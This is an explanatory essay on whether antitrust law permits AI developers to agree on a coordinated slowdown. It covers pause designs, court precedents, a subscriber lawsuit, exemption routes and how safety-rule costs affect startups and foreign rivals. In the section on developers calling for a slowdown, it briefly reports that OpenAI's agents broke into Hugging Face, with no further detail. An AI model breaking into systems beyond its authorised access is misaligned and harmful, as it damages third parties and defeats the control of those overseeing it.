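Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to limits on output. Felstead gives two reasons a court might do so: it has little experience with the type of agreement, or the product couldn't exist without an agreement. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can sell a match. AI developers could argue that courts have little experience with safety pauses, but the second reason wouldn't apply because developers don't need an agreement to sell AI models.

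Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case get three times their losses. If a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for six months, 50 million subscribers would lose $600 million, and the developers would owe $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs could also collect the whole sum from any one developer. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise against a slowdown even if they think a court would probably allow it.

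### Three designs for a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a coordinated pause in 2023. It works like this:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar model, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
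4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

A developer that has to pause alone after failing a safety test loses customers, so it has a reason to test less thoroughly or to dispute the result. If its rivals must pause too, it loses much less by testing honestly and failing. But a developer that has fallen behind might then welcome a failure, because it would hold up the leaders.

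Alaga and Schuett describe versions that differ in what the developers promise, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Design | What each developer promises | Antitrust risk | Would rivals stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press it to pause | Low | Probably not |
| Shared auditor | It promises the auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Moderate to high | Yes, if they have all signed with the same auditor |
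| Binding agreement | It promises the other developers to pause when any of their models fails | High, and perhaps illegal per se | Yes, if they can detect cheating |

Pausing independently is fairly safe under the Sherman Act because its ban on restraining trade applies only to agreements. Companies may watch one another and act alike, as long as each makes its own decision. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behavior can't support a lawsuit without some further sign of an agreement. A developer that pauses in the hope that others will follow is therefore probably within the law, but it risks falling behind rivals that keep going.

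**A shared auditor** keeps developers from making promises directly to one another. Each developer signs its own contract with the auditor, which tests all their models and tells every developer to pause if any model fails. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests would give developers a plausible argument for applying the rule of reason. But one developer's failure would also stop work at developers whose models had passed.

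A court could also treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had illegally agreed with one another to restrict sales to discount clubs, although each had dealt with the retailer Toys "R" Us. The toy makers had wanted assurance that their competitors would restrict sales too, and developers would want the same kind of assurance before signing.

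**A binding agreement** carries the greatest antitrust risk because competitors promise each other to limit what they develop and sell. Under the per se rule, a court would not consider the agreement's purpose, even if it were admirable.

### Why an effective pause is easy to prosecute

By June 2026, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. According to Felstead, Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. These provisions would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also give a plaintiff written proof of the agreement and its terms.

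The first example shows why developers couldn't leave these terms out. Suppose the two firms have no contract but expect to compete over many rounds, and each will race forever if it catches the other cheating. A firm that cheats gains an extra 18 per round until its rival notices, then loses 14 per round while both race. If the rival notices after one round, the cheating firm ends up worse off if at least two more rounds follow. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, the firm has gained 72, and it would take six more rounds to wipe out that gain. A developer that expects to win the race within a few rounds would therefore cheat unless its rivals could catch it quickly.

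The economist George Stigler made a similar argument about cartels in 1964. Companies that fix prices always have a reason to undercut one another secretly, so their agreement lasts only if they can detect the undercutting. Courts therefore treat monitoring and punishment among competitors as signs of collusion. A vague understanding between developers would be harder to prove but easier to break.

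Monitoring AI development is harder than monitoring prices. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the companies, where they would see release plans and trade secrets. An inspector who passed these on to rivals would create a separate antitrust problem.

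### Two cases about safety

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition can be too dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society said that competing on price would lead engineers to produce cheap and unsafe designs. The court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, and that only Congress could make exceptions for dangerous products.

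This limits how far the rule of reason could protect an agreement to pause. Suppose a three-month delay would cost customers $2 billion in postponed benefits and prevent $5 billion in expected harm to third parties. Society would gain a net $3 billion, but a court that followed the 1978 decision would count the $2 billion as harm to competition and disregard the $5 billion.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. The size of the possible disaster is the better ground for treating AI differently. The danger to outsiders carries some weight, because customers have little reason to protect strangers, but bridges and buildings can kill strangers too, and the court knew this when it ruled against the engineers.

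The other important case shows how cooperation on safety can go wrong. American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to work together on pollution controls and share their patents for free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold the technology back and had agreed that none of them would install a device before the others. According to the government, the carmakers told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but did so a year earlier, after the state approved devices from outside suppliers.

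The case ended later that year in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers had to give up the patent-sharing arrangement and stop agreeing on when to install controls. They admitted nothing, so no court established what had happened. In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so.

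In both cases, the complaint was that rivals had stopped competing to make their products cleaner, not that they had slowed down a dangerous product. A pacing agreement that limited capabilities and left developers free to compete on safeguards would avoid that complaint. An agreement that also set a common safety standard might not, if developers treated the standard as a maximum.

### Developers call for a slowdown

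In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. By June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into whether to replace the guidelines, and several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI developers.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for urgency: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, he thought that slowing down by even a year or two, and spending the time on safety, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

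- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's. They would check that it kept its safety promises, and would report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

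A developer can take the first step alone, so it raises little antitrust risk, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that size gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy, which is the problem private verifiers face.

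The second step may be illegal. Holland & Knight explain that the developers might agree on capability checkpoints, so that a model able to break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass set tests before further work. They might also limit the computing power used in training, how they organize training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and asked the government to mediate the discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

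His main rivals replied within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said his company would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Nobody named a date, a limit or a penalty. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes all three as endorsing variations of the proposal, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

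Altman also said the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. By then, OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Those talks seem to have been about cooperating on safety rather than slowing down, which may be why OpenAI was confident they were legal.

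### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They write in the complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", but they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

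They first have to show that an essay and a few supportive replies amounted to an agreement. A 1939 case helps them. The Supreme Court found an illegal conspiracy among film distributors that had each accepted a cinema chain's proposal, knowing their rivals had received it too. But that proposal contained specific terms, such as minimum ticket prices, and the distributors carried them out. The reply "Dario is right" commits SpaceXAI to very little by comparison.

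The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which looks difficult. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so even if the developers had agreed to slow down, Google did not slow down much.

So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Even a weak lawsuit may discourage developers from making a real pacing agreement, since it shows how quickly a better-documented agreement would end up in court.

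### Washington's response

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had been working on an antitrust exemption before Amodei asked for one. They proposed to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. They wanted to attach the exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a place for it in the bill earlier in the year, though it is unclear whether it survived later negotiations. The bill was still unfinished on 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

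The senators' exemption would do little to help developers slow down together, even if it passed. It would let one developer warn another that a model had escaped its controls, but as described it wouldn't let them agree to stop training.

The antitrust agencies have been wary of going further. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the combination would protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes two former officials who also saw no need for a special rule. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws already covered dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley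 Woodward, was more encouraging. He offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and his department was considering new guidance.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies continued to seek antitrust relief and in October had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies.

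The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts on whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, so the government should regulate AI directly. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

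One expert identified a weakness in the majority's position. The rule of reason can handle a pause only if courts may weigh lost competition against greater safety, and the expert thought the 1978 engineers' case probably forbids that. If judges began making such trade-offs, people could also ask them to excuse collusion for all sorts of worthy causes. The expert therefore preferred guidance, which agencies can change more easily than Congress can change a law. But guidance can't overrule the Supreme Court, so it can't fully solve the problem the expert raised.

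### What would the developers limit?

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. He wants Congress to impose a waiting period before developers may use a newly trained model to help build its successors. Freedom Bunker gives the proposed length as 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its most advanced models, except for safety work. It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

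Amodei's waiting period would need no agreement among competitors, because the law would apply to them all. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Amodei presents it as one of five minimum elements of effective legislation. A waiting period is also fairly easy to define, though inspectors would have to check which model wrote which piece of research code.

Developers that preferred to agree on a limit among themselves would need a measure of capability that they all accepted. One candidate is perplexity.

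Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model part of a text and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually comes next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125 to four successive words, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

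The measure gives a single number that usually improves smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, and a test needs only a text that none of the models has seen. But it is a poor guide to how a model compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, though they were far worse than people at most useful work.

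A limit on perplexity could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A developer that had reached the limit could use this method to make its model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text.

A tax on computing power has the same weakness, because developers look for progress that the measure doesn't capture. A pacing agreement could combine perplexity with tests of specific abilities, but each extra measure would give the developers more to argue about. It would also make the agreement cover more of product design, the area that worries antitrust lawyers most.

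### Five ways to make a pause lawful

Developers that wanted to pause together could seek legal protection in several ways. These differ mainly in whether they cover limits on output and whether they stop private lawsuits.

| Route | Could it cover an agreed pause? | Could subscribers still sue over the pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Law that compels a pause | Yes, and it makes an agreement unnecessary | No, if the developers only obey the law |
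| Exemption | Yes, if Congress includes limits on pace | No, if the developers keep to its terms |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Not without an amendment | Yes |
| Agency guidance | It could promise that the agencies would apply the rule of reason | Yes |
| Business review letter | Yes, for one specific plan | Yes |

**A law that requires the pause** would most clearly avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. It would also bind developers that would never have signed an agreement. But Felstead considers it the least likely to pass soon, and Congress would have to decide the difficult questions of what triggers a pause and when it ends.

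An antitrust exemption would let developers agree on a pause without forcing them to. The usual model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about computer threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI, covering information and assistance meant to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models. The government could still ask a court to stop conduct that would be illegal without the exemption. It is unclear whether "assistance" includes a promise to stop training, so a law meant to allow agreements to slow down should do so explicitly.

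**The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** protects joint research and already suits much of developers' shared safety work. Congress passed the original version in 1984, when American companies feared that antitrust law was holding back joint research. Under the act, courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason. A venture that notifies the government and later loses in court owes plaintiffs only their actual losses, which would reduce the damages in the subscription example from $1.8 billion to $600 million.

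Developers could probably use the act to design tests together or compare results. But it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. Felstead thinks this probably leaves a pause unprotected, and suggests amending the act to permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, as long as the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Developers could agree to such a limit in response to a newly discovered dangerous capability, but not because of a general wish to slow down.

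**Agency guidance** is quicker. The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to harm competition. A research collaboration qualified if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work, and other collaborations qualified if their members had no more than 20 percent of the market. A pause works only if nearly every leading developer joins, so it could meet neither condition, and new guidance would need a different test.

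The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a better precedent for sharing warnings. In it, the agencies told companies that they could exchange technical details of threats, provided they didn't share information about prices, output or business plans. A pacing agreement necessarily involves output. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though a court may find it persuasive.

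**A business review letter** addresses one particular plan. The developers would describe their agreement to the Justice Department, which could say that it didn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declined to state its intentions. Even a favorable letter describes only present intentions. Developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. Woodward's offer of a meeting makes a refusal less likely, and a request about a shared auditor would be an easy way to find out which agreements the department would challenge.

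### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The argument for an antitrust exemption starts from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Guidance and review letters leave developers exposed to private lawsuits for triple damages. A pause by one developer mostly helps its competitors, and courts may be unable to count the benefits to third parties. A law that compels a pause could take years, but Amodei warned in September that dangerous agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. If he is roughly right, a temporary exemption would let willing developers act while Congress worked on a better solution.

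Opponents of an antitrust exemption argue persuasively that most safety work does not need one. Developers have already tested one another's models, warned one another about attacks and funded joint research without it. An exemption matters only for agreements that limit what developers build or when they release it, and this is where collusion does the most damage. The carmakers' case shows that cooperation can turn into a promise not to compete on safety. An exemption also would not restrain developers that refuse to join an agreement, and critics see it as protection for the leading companies.

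Developers would also tend to choose the wrong length of pause. Suppose each month of a joint pause saves them $1 billion, net of lost sales, because they can spend less on training and no rival takes their customers. The pause costs customers $2 billion a month. For the first three months it also spares outsiders $3 billion a month, but after that they gain nothing because there is little left to learn from it. Society gains $2 billion a month for three months and then loses $1 billion a month. The developers gain $1 billion every month, so they would like the pause to continue.

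A sensible exemption would therefore let someone other than the developers decide how long a pause lasts. The government could approve the trigger, publish the terms, attend the meetings, set an expiry date and exclude any limit on safety work. These conditions would make the exemption a lot like regulation and considerably better than a private agreement, but it would still be worse than a well-designed law because it would depend on developers volunteering.

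The president may already be able to grant something similar. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to arrange voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and gives those companies a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that competing companies could coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment during the coronavirus pandemic. The section is less suited to an agreement to produce less of something. Such an agreement would also need the support of President Trump, who called fears about AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay.

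## New entrants, foreign rivals and who finally pays

Critics of an antitrust exemption said it would protect the leading developers. People make the same complaint about ordinary safety rules, and whether they are right depends largely on who finally bears the cost. The law determines who pays first, but a developer can then try to recover the money from its customers, investors, workers or suppliers, and whoever can most easily go elsewhere usually pays least.

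### How a cost is passed on

Suppose developers rent out AI agents for $100 a month, and a new rule requires monitoring that costs $10 per agent. In a competitive market, customers pay roughly this share of the cost:

*S* / (*S* + *D*)

Here *S* is the percentage by which developers cut supply when the price they keep falls by 1 percent, and *D* is the percentage by which customers cut purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. If *S* is 1 and *D* is 3, because many customers could easily do without the agents, customers pay $2.50 and developers pay $7.50. If *D* is only 0.5, customers pay $6.67.

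The formula assumes many sellers, so it is only a rough guide to frontier AI. A developer can pass a cost on to its customers more easily when its rivals bear the same cost. If it alone bears the cost, its customers can switch to a rival whose prices haven't changed. This gives a developer that wants to be careful another reason to prefer a law to a voluntary promise.

The developer's share divides in a similar way. A leading researcher can leave for a rival, and a chipmaker with a queue of buyers can sell to someone else, so both are unlikely to accept less money. Investors who have already paid for a data centre can't take their money back, so they bear most of the cost at first. New investors can put their money elsewhere, so over several years developers have to charge more or build less, and more of the cost reaches customers.

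Who finally pays also depends on how a developer charges. In Tsoy's model, a higher price per unit of text raises the cost of each sale a business customer makes, so the business charges its own customers more and sells less. A higher flat subscription fee comes out of the business's profits instead.

Some of this happened under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has made companies protect personal data, keep records of how they use it and delete it on request. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied about 277,000 patent-holding firms outside the EU, which had to comply if they served people in it. Among technology firms, greater exposure to European consumers was associated with a 2.1 percent fall in profits and no change in sales, so investors seem to have paid at first. Employee costs rose by about 10 percent,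 partly because firms had to hire data protection staff. Companies that relied on European suppliers of digital services also lost profits, which Frey and Presidente interpret as suppliers passing on their costs. The fall in exposed firms' profits was no longer detectable from 2019, which is consistent with most of the expense being a one-off. Frey and Presidente caution that something other than the GDPR could explain part of these results.

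### Why a fixed cost favours large firms

Writing a safety plan or testing a model costs about the same however many customers the developer has. Suppose a law's safety requirements cost two developers a fixed $20 million a year each, and each keeps 15 percent of its revenue as profit.

| | Large developer | New developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Duty as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 20% |
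| Profit before the duty | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Profit after the duty | $1.48 billion | −$5 million |

The large developer has no reason to change its prices, because the duty costs the same however much it sells. The new developer can't raise its prices by 20 percent while its rival's prices stay the same, so its investors must cover the loss or close the company. Customers pay later, if so many newcomers close or never start that the remaining developers can charge more. A duty that cost each firm 0.2 percent of revenue would put neither at a disadvantage. The cost of screening users' requests is closer to this kind, because it grows with use.

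The GDPR cost small firms proportionally more. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European firms with similar American ones, using seven years of records from a cloud computing company. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than the American comparison would predict. The paper estimates that the law raised the cost of using data by 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest fifth.

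The effect on total costs was much smaller. For software firms, data became 28 percent more expensive, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5 percent and total production costs by only 0.6 percent. In manufacturing, total production costs rose by less than 0.1 percent. But these figures exclude fixed costs, and the estimates cover only firms active both before and after the law, so they miss any that closed because of it.

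Evidence from mobile apps, which often come from very small developers, suggests that those omissions matter. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to disappear and cut launches of new ones by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so the losses weren't limited to apps that nobody wanted. In the paper's model, consumers eventually lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps, leaving aside any gain in privacy. The study's weakness is that it had few unaffected apps for comparison, because the GDPR applied to apps from anywhere with European users.

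Customers' choices can favour large firms even if compliance costs don't. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers, and market concentration had risen by 17 percent because sites were more likely to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6 percent higher. Sites may have stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators had issued few fines by then.

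The GDPR applies to millions of companies, while rules for frontier AI cover a handful that spend billions on computing. For a developer with a $1 billion research budget, a duty that costs $20 million is a much smaller obstacle than getting enough chips. The websites' behaviour may be the more relevant warning, because a bank might choose an audited developer over a startup that the law had exempted from audits. The exemption would then save the startup money but lose it a customer. Subsidized voluntary audits would help the startup avoid this.

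### A lower bar for newcomers

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models how a looser safety standard for newcomers would affect entry to the language model market. An established company and a newcomer each train a model on a set of examples, labelling some with the answer that performs best and the rest with the safest answer. Each company has a limit on how unsafe its model can be before its reputation suffers, and the established company's limit is stricter because regulators and the public watch it more closely. It must therefore label more of its examples for safety, which lowers its model's performance. The newcomer can enter once its model performs at least as well as the established company's.

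In this model, a newcomer with no safety limit can enter with a finite amount of data even if the established company has an infinite amount. If performance improves with data at a rate taken from real language models, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data at first raises the amount the newcomer needs 16-fold. Later, the same increase raises that amount only about 8-fold, and eventually the newcomer needs no more at all.

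The advantage shrinks quickly as the two limits get closer. Each time the newcomer's potential performance advantage halves, it needs about 8 times as much data, rising to 15 times or more when the advantage is smaller. If the limits were identical, no amount of data would let the newcomer overtake a rival with infinite data.

A lenient standard therefore increases competition but reduces safety, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom. In their analysis, a newcomer enters by matching the leader's performance, so a size exemption would free a model as capable as the leader's from the leader's safety duties. An exemption for less capable models would avoid this but help the newcomer less.

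The result depends on safety always reducing performance and on customers caring only about performance, but the banks and websites above would also care about a supplier's legal risk. The model also omits the cost of computing power and whether the newcomer survives. A newcomer that succeeded would presumably attract the same scrutiny as its rival and lose its advantage.

### Where to draw the line

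SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, bases coverage on both computing power and revenue. An early version used only computing power. Legislators then added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law sets the threshold at $500 million, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

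Anthropic also raised its suggested revenue threshold. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) gave $100 million as an example. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) used $500 million, but set the computing threshold at a tenth of California's.

| Rule or proposal | Computing power used in training | Size of company | Incentive just below the line |
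|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, some duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Any | Stop training early, or copy a larger model's abilities |
| SB 53, most duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates | Delay sales until January |
| Anthropic's 2025 examples | Not part of the examples | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Rent data centres instead of building them |
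| Anthropic's 2026 framework | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | Book AI sales or research under another heading |

A revenue test alone does not cover a company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet. The research spending test in Anthropic's framework would cover it. But if safety research counts towards the $1 billion threshold, a company just below it could stay there by cutting safety research, so the law should exclude that spending.

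Suppose the $20 million duty starts at $500 million in revenue, and a developer keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales. It would need another $50 million in sales to recover that cost, so it would earn more by stopping at $499 million than by reaching $530 million. Companies respond to such thresholds. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that an unusual number of French firms stay just below that size.

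A fast-growing AI company would hardly bother to stay under the $500 million revenue line. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $65 billion in August, more than seven times what it was at the end of 2025. A company growing that fast would pass from $500 million to $550 million in a few weeks. The line matters more to a slow-growing company or one that could sell its technology to a larger company.

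Phasing in the cost would remove the jump. A fee of 4 percent of revenue above $500 million, capped at $20 million, would charge a company with $550 million only $2 million. That wouldn't pay for a full audit, but the fees could go into a pool that funds full audits of every covered company. The cap would then have to be higher than $20 million, so that the largest developers made up what their smaller rivals didn't pay.

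### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He says the company uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out startups and freely available models. He says a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (DMV offices issue driving licences in America), with long queues for approval.

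The argument was especially heated in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at lower cost. Quartz reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging governments not to restrict such models, and that Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic didn't sign, and Sacks suggested that the company was using safety to shield its own closed models from competition.

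Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He proposed three other measures:

- tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments
- a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one
- compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from startups and universities

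In August he added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and give smaller ones an advantage. Its proposed size thresholds support this claim, because they would exempt a startup with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget. Anthropic's head of state policy told WIRED it was hard to imagine a startup reaching $500 million, though WIRED suggested a handful might. A duty that costs $20 million would take 4 percent of revenue at a company that had just reached that threshold, but 0.03 percent at Anthropic. The exemption therefore protects the smallest companies better than it protects the ones most likely to challenge Anthropic soon.

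The first two measures would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese rivals. The third formally treats open and closed models alike, but it would be harder on open ones. A closed developer can add a filter or withdraw its model if a test missed something. An open-weight developer can't recall copies, and users can remove its safeguards, so it would have to show that the model was safe without them. This heavier burden reflects a real difference in risk. An open-weight developer would also find it harder to pass on the cost of the tests, since many of its users pay it nothing.

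Motives don't settle much here, because nearly everyone in the dispute stood to gain from their position. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a downloaded model. A rule can help the leading companies and still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite food safety rules that large chains probably find easier to follow. But a restaurant can make money in one neighbourhood, while a frontier developer needs billions of dollars to compete. Safety rules would add little to that barrier if they cost tens of millions, and far more if they gave officials unlimited time to approve a model.

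Anthropic's more recent draft bill would limit that power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That makes long queues unlikely. But the bill would also override some state laws, which would spare large developers the cost of following several sets of rules.

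### When rivals abroad don't pay

Sacks also argues that a regulator would handicap the United States against China. Climate economists call the underlying problem leakage. When one country makes an activity more expensive, some of it moves to countries that don't.

Suppose a country's developers cause 100 units of harm a year, and a safety rule halves the harm from each sale. The rule also raises prices, so a tenth of customers switch to foreign models that cause three times as much harm per sale as the newly regulated ones. Domestic harm falls to 45 units and foreign harm rises by 15, for a total of 60. This leakage cancels 27 percent of the domestic reduction, but the rule is still well worth having. It would increase total harm only if more than half the customers switched.

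The GDPR limited this problem by applying to foreign companies that served Europeans, so a European company gained little by moving abroad. A safety law that covered every model offered in the country would work the same way for companies with paying customers there. Foreign developers also face some costs at home. Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, for example, are stricter than American ones.

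Downloadable models are harder to deal with because they need no local seller. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that in December 2026 the best ones were only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

With a lead that short, lost time matters more than money. A $20 million duty would barely slow a leading American developer, but a rule that delayed every release by three months could use up the whole lead. That loss wouldn't grow with each release, because releases would come three months later but at the same pace. The lead might shrink by less than three months. Amodei says Chinese developers extract capability from American models through distillation, so delaying American releases would give them less to copy.

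### A border charge for AI

The EU's carbon border charge is the best-known remedy for leakage. European factories need permits for their carbon dioxide emissions, which makes their steel more expensive than steel from countries without a carbon price. For years the EU reduced this disadvantage by giving factories many permits for free. It is phasing out the free permits by 2034 and phasing in a charge on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizer and a few other goods.

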